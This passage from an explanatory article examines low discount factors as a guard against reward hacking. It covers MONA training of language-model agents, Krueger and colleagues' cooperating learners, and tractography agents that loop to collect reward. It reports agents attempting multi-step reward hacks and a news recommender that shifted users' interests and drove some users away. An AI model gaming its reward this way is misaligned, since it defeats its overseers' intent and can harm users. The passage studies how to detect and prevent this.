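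Krueger and colleagues largely prevented cooperation by moving the learners between copies of the environment at every step, so that another learner received the benefit of each cooperative act. This method failed in their simulation of a news recommender, which learned to predict what users would click. Population-based training made the recommender's predictions more accurate, but it also changed users' interests more and drove some types of user away faster. The recommender itself learned from one prediction at a time and had no γ.

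The same problem could affect MONA. If a developer trained twenty agents with MONA and kept the one with the highest total reward, this selection would favour any agent that had happened to find a multi-step hack. Farquhar and colleagues say that they chose settings that worked for both methods and didn't tune them to a specific quantity.

### A low discount against going in circles

An older example from medical imaging uses a low γ to counter a simpler form of reward hacking. Tractography reconstructs the paths of nerve fibres in the brain from magnetic resonance images. In *What Matters in Reinforcement Learning for Tractography*, Théberge, Descoteaux and colleagues (2023) train an agent to trace a path step by step. Each step earns up to 1 for following the local fibre direction and continuing in line with the previous step, so a longer path can collect more reward even if it goes in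 circles.

They selected discount factors between 0.5 and 0.85, which correspond to effective horizons of 2 to about 7 steps. They suggest that a low γ may discourage the agent from looping to collect reward. Suppose the agent can follow a fibre for ten more steps at a reward of 1 each, or turn off into a loop that gives a reward of 0.7 per step for 100 steps. At γ = 0.85, the fibre is worth 5.4 and the loop 4.7. At γ = 0.99, the fibre is worth 9.6 and the loop 44. The agent follows the fibre only if γ is below about 0.89.

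The suggestion is tentative, and the choice of low values conflicts with an earlier finding by the same group. Even if it is right, γ is a device of the algorithm here, because the researchers judge the finished paths by whether they connect the right regions, not by discounted reward. A low γ also leaves the faulty reward in place, so a loop that gave as much reward per step as the fibre would attract the agent again. *TractOracle* (2024) instead changes the reward by adding a term for whether the path so far is anatomically plausible.

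### Evidence that a goal is short-sighted

One has to know how long a step is before treating a low γ as evidence about an agent's goal. In the programming environment, a step is a whole reply of up to 4,096 tokens, so even with γ = 0 between replies, the agent can receive credit for a trick that it sets up at the start of a reply and completes at the end. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make steps no larger than the overseer can judge accurately.

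Training records should also show whether any reward or approval depended on later outcomes, and how the developers chose among settings, runs and saved versions of the model. Choosing by results on long tasks makes later reward count again, as it did with the cooperating learners. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a language model may already have a character that leads it to pursue hacks before this stage, and MONA only avoids adding an incentive for them. Earlier training with a long horizon could give the model such tendencies.

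Behaviour in a test like Krueger and colleagues' game is more direct evidence, because the short-sighted and far-sighted choices differ. An agent that gives up reward now for more reward later has failed, whatever its γ. Passing is harder to interpret, since an agent may pass because it never discovered the better long-term plan. It helps to compare the agent with one that has the same abilities but ordinary training, which should find the plan if it is within reach. Farquhar and colleagues made this comparison in the programming and loan environments. In the programming environment, they also confirmed that both kinds of agent had tried multi-step hacks during training. The MONA agents did not adopt the hacks they had tried, which is better evidence of short-sighted training than the value of γ.
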